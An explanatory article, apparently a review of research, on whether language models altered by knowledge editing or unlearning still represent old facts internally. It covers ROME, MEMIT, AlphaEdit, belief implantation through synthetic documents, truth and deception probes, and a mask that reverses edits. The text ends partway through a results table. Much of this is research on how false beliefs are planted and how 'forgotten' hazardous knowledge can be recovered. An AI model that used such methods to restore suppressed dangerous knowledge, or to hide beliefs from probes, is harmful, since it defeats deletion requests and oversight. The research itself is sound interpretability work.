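# Do edited models still internally represent truths they no longer state?

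## What do editing and unlearning change, and what could be left behind?

Knowledge editing and unlearning both alter a trained language model so that it stops stating something it used to state. Knowledge editing replaces the old answer with a new one, while unlearning aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Developers use these methods because facts go out of date, people ask companies to delete their personal records, publishers object when a model reproduces their articles, and developers would rather not release a model that can explain how to make a weapon. Retraining a large model from scratch for every such request would be far too expensive. However, either method may change the model's answers without removing the old information from the model.

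### How a model recalls a fact

Given the words "Marie Curie discovered", a typical language model continues with "radium". *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate editing. After the edit, the model continues with "krypton", which is false because William Ramsay and Morris Travers discovered krypton.

The model begins by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The vector that the model holds for a token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Every layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the hidden state at "discovered" can take in material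 from "Curie". The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network) processes each position by itself. Both blocks add their result to what was already there:

hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model's next token comes from those probabilities.

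The numbers in all these matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers questions. The model computes new hidden states for each text and doesn't keep them afterwards. So there are two places to look for radium: the weights, and the hidden states they produce when someone asks about Curie.

Researchers partly understand how the fact gets from the weights to the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced three steps in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. First, early MLP blocks add various information about the subject to the hidden state at its last token, here "Curie". Attention then carries the relation to the final position (in this short prompt, "discovered" is already there). Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute that fits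 the relation from the subject's hidden state. When the researchers stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. They also used the model's output matrix to convert the subject's hidden state into words, and nearly half of the top 50 words were closely associated with the subject.

Later work complicates this picture. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that the subject's hidden state must pass through before the model can give the right answer. The set averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, and no single layer was responsible for a fact. In roughly 80% of cases, a second, deeper set of layers also sufficed, though they acknowledge that the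 model may never use these backup routes when nobody interferes with it. The location of recall also seems to vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) places it in early MLP blocks for Llama 3.1 8B and in early attention blocks for most Qwen models. A change made in one place to remove a fact may therefore leave another route to "radium" open.

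### Three ways to alter the model

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o), and an edit as

e = (s, r, o → o*)

where o* is the new object. The running example is then (Marie Curie, discovered, radium → krypton). The subject and the relation stay as they were. Other answers ought to change all the same: the atomic number of the element that Curie discovered should go from 88 to 36. Zhong and colleagues tested consequences of this sort with questions that chain several facts together, such as who is married to the British prime minister after an edit has replaced the prime minister. GPT-J could answer 40.5% of the chained questions before editing. After edits with a method called ROME it gave the right new answer to 7.4%, although it repeated 88.3% of the edited facts themselves correctly. A successful edit, in the narrow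 sense of the definition, is therefore compatible with a good deal of the old picture staying in place.

ROME is a weight edit, a knowledge edit that computes a direct change to a few weight matrices. It changes one MLP block. Its successor, MEMIT, changes several neighbouring blocks and can insert many facts at once, and AlphaEdit is a more recent method of the same family. All three choose the change so that the subject's hidden state leads to the new object. They are based on the idea that MLP blocks act as a memory whose entries can be overwritten. Holmov and colleagues object that usually the only evidence for overwriting has been that the model's answer changed.

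Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) implants a claim through further training, without anyone deciding in advance which weights should change. A second language model writes thousands of documents that treat the claim as true, and the developer trains the first model on them much as if they were ordinary web text. For krypton, these might be obituaries of Curie, chemistry textbook chapters and museum guides, all of which mention her discovery of the gas in passing. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) also implants more than a single triple. It starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences, so that the documents can cover details such as why Curie was working on gases.

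Unlearning starts from data, and it supplies no new object. The developer names a forget set, meaning the data or facts that the model should lose, and the rest of the training data forms the retain set. The standard of success is the retain model, which is the model one would have got by training without the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for procedures that meet this standard at least approximately. With D for the training data and F for the forget set, they require

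Unlearn(Train(D), F) ≈ Train(D without F)

where the comparison is between probability distributions, because training involves chance. A good result by this standard can look odd. If F contains every document that says Curie discovered radium, the retain model may answer "polonium", or it may guess "radium" from a stray mention of the Radium Institute in Paris. A model that refuses all questions about Curie would match neither behaviour.

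Real requests rarely specify F so cleanly. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a fact may derive from records that nobody can identify. It is hard to imagine anyone listing every page that connects Curie with radium. Many papers therefore use "unlearning" more loosely, for any training that makes a model behave as if it lacked the information, and this sense is now the more common one.

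Most of the methods act on the model's outputs. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set. It adjusts the weights to make the next token of a text less probable, so that "radium" becomes less likely after "Marie Curie discovered". *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) notes that unrestrained gradient ascent wrecks the model. A common remedy is to train on the retain set at the same time. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts the techniques that teach chatbots to prefer some replies over others, and treats the forget-set answers as replies to avoid. A third approach trains the model to say "I don't know".

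RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the hidden states that forget-set text produces towards random targets, which leaves the later layers with little they can turn into an answer. Like gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" training, RMU changes the model's weights, but its training scores a vector in the middle of the network, while theirs scores the output words. Neither score measures whether the weights still hold the association between Curie and radium. Yoon and colleagues therefore class gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression and RMU as obfuscation, and hold that neither is unlearning in their strict sense.

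### Suppression, erasure and displacement

If an altered model no longer says "radium", its weights may still hold the old fact even though it no longer reaches the output. Xu and colleagues call an intervention "behavioral suppression" when it blocks an answer but the underlying influence may remain recoverable. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which supposedly forgotten material came back after a paraphrase of the question, a little further training, or quantization, a routine step that stores the weights at lower precision to save memory.

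Erasure is the stronger result, and usually what people who ask for deletion have in mind. The weights no longer hold the fact, so rewording the question or inspecting the model's internals should recover it no better than from a retain model. Many results fall between suppression and erasure. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls one such level representation-level attenuation, in which the knowledge is weaker but still present, and treats true forgetting as an open challenge. The survey also relates the levels to what an attacker can do. Suppression may be enough against someone who can only type ordinary questions, but forgetting has to withstand someone who has the weights.

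In displacement, which is mainly a concern of knowledge editing, the model represents the new claim as true and the old fact as false. It would then represent "Marie Curie discovered radium" as false, just as it does "Marie Curie discovered helium". Slocum and colleagues report that claims implanted by SDF often have hidden states that resemble those of genuine knowledge, with exceptions where the claim contradicts basic facts about the world. The old fact need not be erased. A historian of science can know what the phlogiston theory said and class it as false, and a model's weights could likewise keep the link between Curie and radium while the model represents the sentence about her discovery as false.

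### Four claims about the old fact

Much of the disagreement about altered models comes from the word "know". Saying that the edited model still knows a fact about radium could mean any of four things. The fact may be *stored* in the weights. It may be *decodable*, meaning that something like a small classifier trained for the purpose can extract it from the hidden states. The model may *represent it as true*, marking the sentence about radium the way it marks other true sentences. Or the fact may be *used*, meaning that it affects the model's answers. Erasure rules out all four, displacement rules out only that the model represents the old fact as true, and suppression rules out none of them.

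A model can store a fact in its weights without that fact being decodable from its hidden states on a given prompt. If the edited model answers "krypton" to the bare prompt, but writes "radium" when continuing an encyclopedia article on Curie that has not yet named the element, the association must still be somewhere in the weights. It may be absent from the hidden states during the bare prompt, if the edit diverts the computation before the fact is loaded. Unedited models show a related gap. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it in something close to its original context, and as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, two of which ran in reverse (the equivalent of going from radium to Curie). Frontier models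 such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without reasoning first they failed to recall 25–33%. The test measured only behaviour, so it shows that models store facts they can't reliably recall, but not what the hidden states contained when recall failed.

Decoding a word from a hidden state also doesn't show that the model represents the related claim as true. Texts about Curie often mention radium, so the hidden state at her name could carry the word by association even if the model classed the claim that she discovered it as false. Geva and colleagues' readouts show how loose such associations are. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the hidden state in GPT-2 yielded "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Extracting "radium" from an edited model therefore shows only that the model associates the word with Curie.

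A model may represent a fact as true without that affecting its answer. The closest evidence comes from unedited models. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of three such models to tell right answers from wrong ones. On about 1,700 questions, the classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the models' own output probabilities did, by a relative 40% on average, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. An edited model might likewise represent the truth about radium but answer "krypton" every time. One objection is that the classifier learned the distinction from its labelled examples, and the model itself may not make it.

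To show that a model uses information in its hidden states, researchers have to interfere with the computation. In activation patching, for instance, they replace a hidden state with one from another run and check whether the answer changes. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, did something similar with questions about which continent a country lies in. In a small Qwen model, they could read from the hidden states which country the question named before changes to that information began to affect the later computation, so reading alone would have dated its influence too early. A model can also use a fact that a classifier labels false. If an edited model says that Marie Curie discovered krypton but gives the atomic number of the element she discovered as 88, which is radium's, then radium is still affecting its answers, however the classifier labels the sentence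 "Marie Curie discovered radium".

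## How can a probe show what a model represents as true?

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's hidden state to label a statement true or false. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. If an edited model says that Marie Curie discovered krypton, researchers can feed it the sentence "Marie Curie discovered radium" and apply the probe to the hidden state at the end of the sentence. The probe only judges statements that someone supplies, while a generative probe tries to write out the answer. What researchers can conclude about the model from the label depends on how they fitted the probe and what else could have produced the same label.

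### Fitting a probe

Researchers start with statements whose truth nobody disputes, make about half of them false, and run each one through the model. From each run they keep one hidden state. They usually take it at the last word or the full stop, because only there has attention had access to the whole sentence, and often from a middle layer, since early layers mostly carry wording and the last ones prepare the next token. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers (4,096 in a typical 7-billion-parameter model), but two invented ones are enough to show the arithmetic:

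| Statement | Hidden state | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | (4, 1) | true |
| Paris is in Japan. | (2, 0) | false |
| Gold is a metal. | (2, 3) | true |
| Gold is a gas. | (0, 2) | false |

The simplest method is the difference of means. The true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 1), so the direction from false to true is (2, 1). To score a new hidden state (x₁, x₂), multiply it by this direction, coordinate by coordinate, add up, and subtract the value for the point halfway between the two averages, which is 5.5:

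score = 2x₁ + x₂ − 5.5

A positive score means true, and all four training statements come out right.

Logistic regression instead turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability that the statement is true, and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. On these four statements, it gives the direction (1, 1) and labels a statement true if its coordinates add up to more than 3.5. This also labels all four statements correctly, but (1, 1) is not the direction along which truth varies. Making a statement true always moves its hidden state by (2, 1), while changing the topic from Paris to gold moves it by (−2, 2). Logistic regression misses the truth direction because it finds the one unaffected by topic, since moving by (−2, 2) leaves the sum of the coordinates unchanged. Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out this weakness in *The Geometry of Truth*.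 It matters when researchers push hidden states along the direction they have found.

Suppose the example comes from a model edited to say "krypton". After "Marie Curie discovered radium." its hidden state is (3, 1), which scores 1.5, so the probe labels the sentence true. After "Marie Curie discovered krypton." the hidden state is (1, 0), which scores −3.5, so the probe labels that sentence false. For the unfinished sentence "Marie Curie discovered", the model's last layer produces (1, 2). If the output matrix holds (2, 0) for radium and (0, 2) for krypton, multiplying each by (1, 2) entry by entry and adding gives a score of 2 for radium and 4 for krypton. Krypton is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as radium, and the model writes "krypton". The results from the probe and the output matrix can differ because the two are applied to different vectors, from different layers and different texts.

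The last step is to test the probe on topics absent from its training data. A probe that works only on sentences about cities may be detecting something specific to cities rather than truth.

### From accuracy to causal tests

After writing "The sun orbits the Earth", a model should predict different text from what it would predict after writing the reverse, perhaps a remark that people used to think so. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, inferred from this that a model's hidden states should carry information about truth. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, trained a probe (a small neural network) to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states for five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for another. Giving the first model a few labelled examples and asking it whether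 a statement was true worked barely better than chance. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy model. When true statements tend to appear next to other true statements in the training text, the toy model first memorises individual facts and much later learns to separate true from false, which improves its predictions.

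Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on a larger model and got similar accuracy. But probes trained only on affirmative sentences scored 37–41%, worse than chance, on scientific facts negated with "not". Adding the affirmative versions of the test sentences to the training data, along with 550 negated sentences about companies, raised this only to 53–60%. The probes relied on something that correlated with truth in affirmative sentences but not reliably in negated ones.

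A probe may be detecting mere association rather than truth, since "Paris" and "France" also belong together in "Paris is not in France". Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on statements together with their opposites, in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, in both "larger than" and "smaller than" forms, were over 95% accurate on whether a Spanish word had the stated English meaning. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier using only the wording scored 49% on this transfer, against 97% for the probes. But when the training data contained only "larger than" and the test only "smaller than", the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 7%, getting nearly every answer backwards, and the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 55%. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained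 on simple affirmative facts get negations backwards in early layers but handle them well in middle ones. These later results confirm the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found, but also show that varied training data and a well-chosen layer can often avoid it.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They gave it some translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then an unlabelled one, and added the probe's direction to the hidden states of the unlabelled translation. In the invented example, adding (2, 1) to the krypton sentence at (1, 0) gives (3, 1), where the radium sentence was. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones). In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. The logistic regression direction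 scored 0.33, although the two directions classified the translations about equally well.

A difference-of-means direction that separated likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text scored 0.70 for causal effect, even though it was a poor guide to truth across the datasets. A large causal effect is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth in particular.

### Probes without labels

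All of these probes learn from labels that people supply. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without them in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation and looks for a probe whose probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ for the two add up to one. For each pair it minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

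where the second term keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. As Levinstein and Herrmann summarise the results, accuracy was often over 80% and slightly better than the models' own answers. It was only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model tested that had the design now standard for chatbots.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the formula doesn't identify knowledge specifically. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a chemist, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the property holds, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms are then zero, so the probe is perfect by this standard regardless of which answer is true.

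In practice, the method does find such properties. When Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to questions about film reviews, many of the probes learned to tell the two words apart, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes predicted her answers, and only their random starting values determined which ones did. Levinstein and Herrmann got at most 57% accuracy with the method, and their probes had mostly learned to detect negation. Edited models add a further difficulty, because a model that consistently represents krypton as Curie's discovery satisfies the formula just as well as one that represents radium that way.

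### Right answers behind wrong outputs

In ordinary data, most true statements are also ones the model would make. To separate truth from what a model would say, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give wrong answers on cue. They finetuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt names Alice and makes a systematic error when the prompt names Bob, such as adding one to the first digit of every sum or naming a region's most populous city as its capital.

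They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. With Alice, the right answer and the model's output coincide, so a probe could have picked up either one. With Bob they differ, and a probe that had learned to predict the output would reproduce his mistakes. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing). To put results on a common scale, Mallen and colleagues computed how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovers:

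share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling from one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts.

The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. It compares the hidden states for the same question followed by each possible answer. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The same method then reached an AUROC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering 75% of the gap. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54%. By subject, the best method recovered 92% on which hemisphere a city lies in, but only 40% on a set of science questions. Finetuning had barely taught the models Bob's mistakes about capitals and authors of books, so there was little gap to recover on those subjects.

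Results again depended on the layer. On Bob's questions, probes on middle layers usually kept giving the right answer, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to his. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on familiar data as at the best layer. They also fitted a detector to the probes' scores on Alice's easy questions, without showing it any of Bob's. It distinguished his hard questions from hers with an AUROC of about 0.95, so it could detect unusual activity inside the model without anyone knowing the right answers.

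These experiments show that a model's hidden states can carry the right answer while it outputs a wrong one, but there are two reasons for caution in applying this result to edited models. First, probes trained on Bob's answers also tended to find those answers in Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly, so an answer that a probe can read need not be one the model treats as true. Second, a quirky model must still produce the right answers whenever Alice appears, whereas a model edited to say "krypton" in every context has no such need to retain "radium". Mallen and colleagues mention a related case that they didn't test, a model whose answers never come from a process that tracks the truth.

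Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found a similar gap in models that nobody had trained to be wrong. Probes worked best at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer reply about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions in one Mistral model, a probe there separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the end of the reply and 0.75 for the best method that used only output probabilities. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some categories, including questions to which the model mostly gave the same wrong answer or alternated between a right and a wrong one. This method works only if the right answer is among the 30, so if an edited model never writes "radium", researchers have to supply the word themselves.

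Orgad and colleagues also tested whether probes transfer between ten datasets, from trivia to arithmetic and film reviews. The probes seldom did better than output probabilities alone, except between tasks that call for similar skills. They conclude that models have several notions of truth. This seems to conflict with the idea of a single truth direction, but Marks and Tegmark used short declarative statements, whereas Orgad and colleagues looked for errors in the models' own replies to quite different tasks. For an edit about Curie, a probe trained on other factual statements seems the safer choice.

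### What a reading can confuse with truth

Suppose a probe labels "Marie Curie discovered radium" true in a model edited to output "krypton" instead. That label can't simply reflect the model's output. If the probe had labelled the krypton sentence true, the edit may have displaced the old fact, or the probe may only be tracking what the model would output. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by checking the probe on questions where the model's output is known to be wrong for some other reason, as with Bob. They should also compare the probe with output probabilities, since it may provide no information beyond them.

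A probe might also track what most people say instead of what is true, and this is harder to rule out. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would fit the usual training data as well as truth does, including "commonly believed", "easily verified online" and "believed by person X". Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't separate truth from common belief with their statements. The radium example can't separate them either, because nearly everything written about Curie agrees with the facts. Popular misconceptions that the model can correct would be a better test, because the common answer differs from the true one.

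A character's opinion can interfere in the same way. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models answer as people with false convictions, such as conspiracy theorists, and applied eight existing probes to 8,916 responses. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers both came from the same character. Tests should therefore hold the character fixed and vary only the truth of the answer. Results from role-play may also not carry over to beliefs instilled by training. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), deception probes did much worse on specially trained models than on models prompted to lie.

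A probe may also respond to how typical a text is. Sentences linking Curie with radium are common, which is enough for a model to assign them a high probability. Probability is a poor measure of truth because it also depends on sentence length and word frequency, as Azaria and Mitchell note. Negated statements make a good control. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 on negated statements about cities and −0.89 on negated translations, because the model assigns a high probability to false completions such as "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on such negated statements.

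Two easier checks apply to any probe. A classifier given only the words of the statements shows how well wording alone predicts which are true. Probes with random weights show how often a direction separates true from false by chance, and Mallen and colleagues found that directions that do so reasonably well are fairly common. A two-way probe also has to label every statement true or false, even if the edited model represents neither radium nor krypton as Curie's discovery. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) instead uses a probe with more than two classes.

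### Reading a model after an edit

An edit can also make a previously accurate probe wrong. Suppose that further training shifts every hidden state in the invented example by (−1, −1). The radium sentence moves from (3, 1) to (2, 0), and the old probe now scores it −1.5 and labels it false, even though the true and false statements have kept their positions relative to each other. Refitting the probe on the shifted statements about Paris and gold lowers the threshold from 5.5 to 2.5, and the radium sentence scores 1.5 again.

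Refitting wouldn't help if the edit shifted only the sentences about Curie, as a weight edit aimed at her name might. The Paris and gold statements would stay where they were, and so would the threshold. The radium sentence would score −1.5 and the krypton sentence −6.5, so the probe would label both false. The gap between them would still be 5, the same as between the true and false sentences about Paris. The gap is therefore worth reporting alongside the labels and comparing with the gap for unedited facts. Adding the edited fact to the probe's training data, as adversarial probing does with implanted falsehoods, may teach the probe to recognise traces of the edit instead of falsehood.

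How researchers alter a model seems to affect what a probe can recover. Mallen and colleagues made most of their quirky models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they retrained all the weights instead, the share recovered fell from 76% to 69% for the best method and from 68% to 57% for difference of means. But they fitted these probes after finetuning, so we can learn little from the comparison about probes fitted before finetuning and then used on the finetuned model.

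A probe can accurately read information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or trade on them. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they count a pattern as a representation of truth only if it carries information about what is true, the model uses it for its task, and it can be wrong.

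Researchers can test whether a model uses a probe's direction by pushing the model's hidden states along that direction, but the result applies only to the output they measure. Marks and Tegmark used this kind of intervention to change whether a model labelled a finished statement TRUE or FALSE. A model could use a direction for such judgements but not for recalling a name. To test the edited model, researchers would push its hidden states along the direction while it processes "Marie Curie discovered" and check whether its answer changes from "krypton" back to "radium". They would also check that an equally large push in a random direction does not have the same effect.

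## Do direct edits to the weights erase the old fact or suppress it?

A ROME edit changes only one matrix in one layer. Hochman and colleagues found that models usually have more than one route to a fact, so such a small change is unlikely to erase everything the model stores about Curie and radium. The mathematics of the edit shows exactly what it overwrites. To find out what survives, researchers have tried to recover the old answer by undoing part of the edit or changing the prompt.

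### The ROME update

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed ROME (rank-one model editing) to test an idea about where models store facts. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 facts that it could complete correctly and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored hidden states one at a time to their original values. Restoring the state at the last token of the name, in a middle layer, brought back 8.7 points. At that position the MLP blocks contributed much more than attention, so the researchers chose to edit an MLP block.

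An MLP block contains two matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the hidden state at "Curie" into a vector k, called the key. The second, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which the block adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that has stored many pairs of keys and values. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values the columns of V, the W with the smallest squared error satisfies

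WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

They assume that training has brought W to this point. To insert a new pair (k\*, v\*), they look for the matrix Ŵ that keeps the error on the old pairs as small as possible while returning exactly v\* for k\*. The standard method for such constrained problems, Lagrange multipliers, gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives the update:

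Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank-one" means. The condition Ŵk\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

For any other key k, the edited matrix returns Wk + Λ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk). The edit therefore shifts every output along Λ, by an amount that depends on how much its key overlaps with the edited key. Nobody can list all the keys a model has stored, but the formula needs only C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from a sample of Wikipedia text.

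Suppose W has two inputs and two outputs, and the first output pushes the model towards "radium" and the second towards "krypton". Curie's key k\* is (1, 2), for which W returns (5, 1), and the edit should make it return (1, 5). Suppose also that C is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, because the old facts use the second input more heavily. Then C⁻¹k\* is (1, 0.5), its product with k\* is 2, and Λ is (−4, 4)/2 = (−2, 2).

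| | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row of W | 3, 1 | −2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Second row of W | 1, 0 | +2, +1 | 3, 1 |

Curie's key now returns (1, 5). A subject with the key (1, −2) still gets (1, 1), because its key doesn't overlap with hers in the relevant sense. As an unwanted side effect, a subject with the key (1, 0) gets half of Curie's change and moves from (3, 1) to (1, 3). Real keys have thousands of coordinates, so there is much more room to keep subjects apart.

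Meng and colleagues compute k\* by averaging the key at the end of Curie's name over several short random prefixes. They use gradient descent to find v\*, a vector that makes the model continue "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" when substituted for the block's output at "Curie". A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuations of "Marie Curie is a" close to what they were.

ROME does overwrite something, since Curie's key no longer retrieves the old value within the edited matrix. But the objective only rewards a high probability for "krypton", and the probability of "radium" falls because the probabilities must add up to one. ROME doesn't search the other layers for the old association. The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with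 Seattle first, and that changing both takes two edits. An edit to "Marie Curie discovered" would therefore probably leave "The chemist who discovered radium was" largely unchanged.

The method works well on ordinary tests. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts, to check whether an edit holds for reworded prompts without spreading to similar subjects. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave a higher probability to the new object than to the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases with reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have changed, the old object was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. When they edited Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated claims that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. The edit had affected more than the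 word "medicine", but this doesn't show whether the model still represented his field as physics.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME's formula inserts one pair at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced its exact constraint with a compromise, so that MEMIT can insert thousands of facts together. They minimise the total error on the old and new pairs, which gives

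Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ contains the new keys, R is the difference between the values they should return and the values they return now, and C₀ takes the place of C, with a weight that sets how strongly the old pairs count. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, using six in GPT-J (layers 3 to 8). It first finds the hidden state at the last of these layers that would produce the new answer. The first layer then supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 true facts, GPT-J gave the right answer for 96.7% of them, compared with 21.0% when ROME inserted the same facts one after another.

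Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, went further in protecting other knowledge. MEMIT only penalises changes to the old outputs, whereas AlphaEdit rules them out, at least for a sample of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. If K₀ contains the keys of these facts, AlphaEdit multiplies the change by a projection matrix P chosen so that PK₀ is zero. It follows that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the two-dimensional example, the edit happened to leave the output for the key (1, −2) unchanged. AlphaEdit is designed to do the same for all the sampled keys at once, but it does so only approximately, because in practice P also keeps directions along which the sampled keys have very small components. In a test with 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits on CounterFact succeeded, compared with 65.7% of MEMIT's.

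These improvements make edits more reliable and less damaging, but they don't make erasure more likely. AlphaEdit is designed to change as little of the model's behaviour as possible, and that behaviour includes whatever the model can retrieve about radium through keys other than Curie's.

### One mask for many edits

If ROME leaves the old fact in place, disabling the edit should bring it back. Restoring the original matrix wouldn't test this, since the fact may have been stored in that matrix. Holmov and colleagues (May 2026) instead looked for a set of weights that they could switch off in any edited model, whatever the edit was about. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with one entry for each weight in the edited matrix. Where the mask has a zero, it sets the edited weight to zero rather than restoring its old value.

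They trained a single mask on many edits at once, with three aims: the model should prefer the old object to the new one, the mask should remove few weights, and the model's predictions should stay close to those of the original model. In slightly simplified notation, the loss is

β·KL + max(0, share removed − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − log[P(old)/P(new)])

KL measures how much the masked model's predictions differ from the original model's, and β scales it. The second term penalises the mask only if it removes more than 10% of the weights. The third term becomes zero once the old object is about 20 times as probable as the new one. The mask's entries can take values between zero and one during training, and Holmov and colleagues round them afterwards.

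For ROME, they trained on 3,000 CounterFact edits and tested on 1,700 others, making each edit in a separate copy of the model. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts together, trained the mask on just one of the edited layers, and tested it on a different batch of 1,000. The models were GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion), and Qwen2.5 (7 billion).

| Edit | Model | Weights removed from the layer | Reversed, training | Reversed, held out | Same top word as original, held out |
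|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
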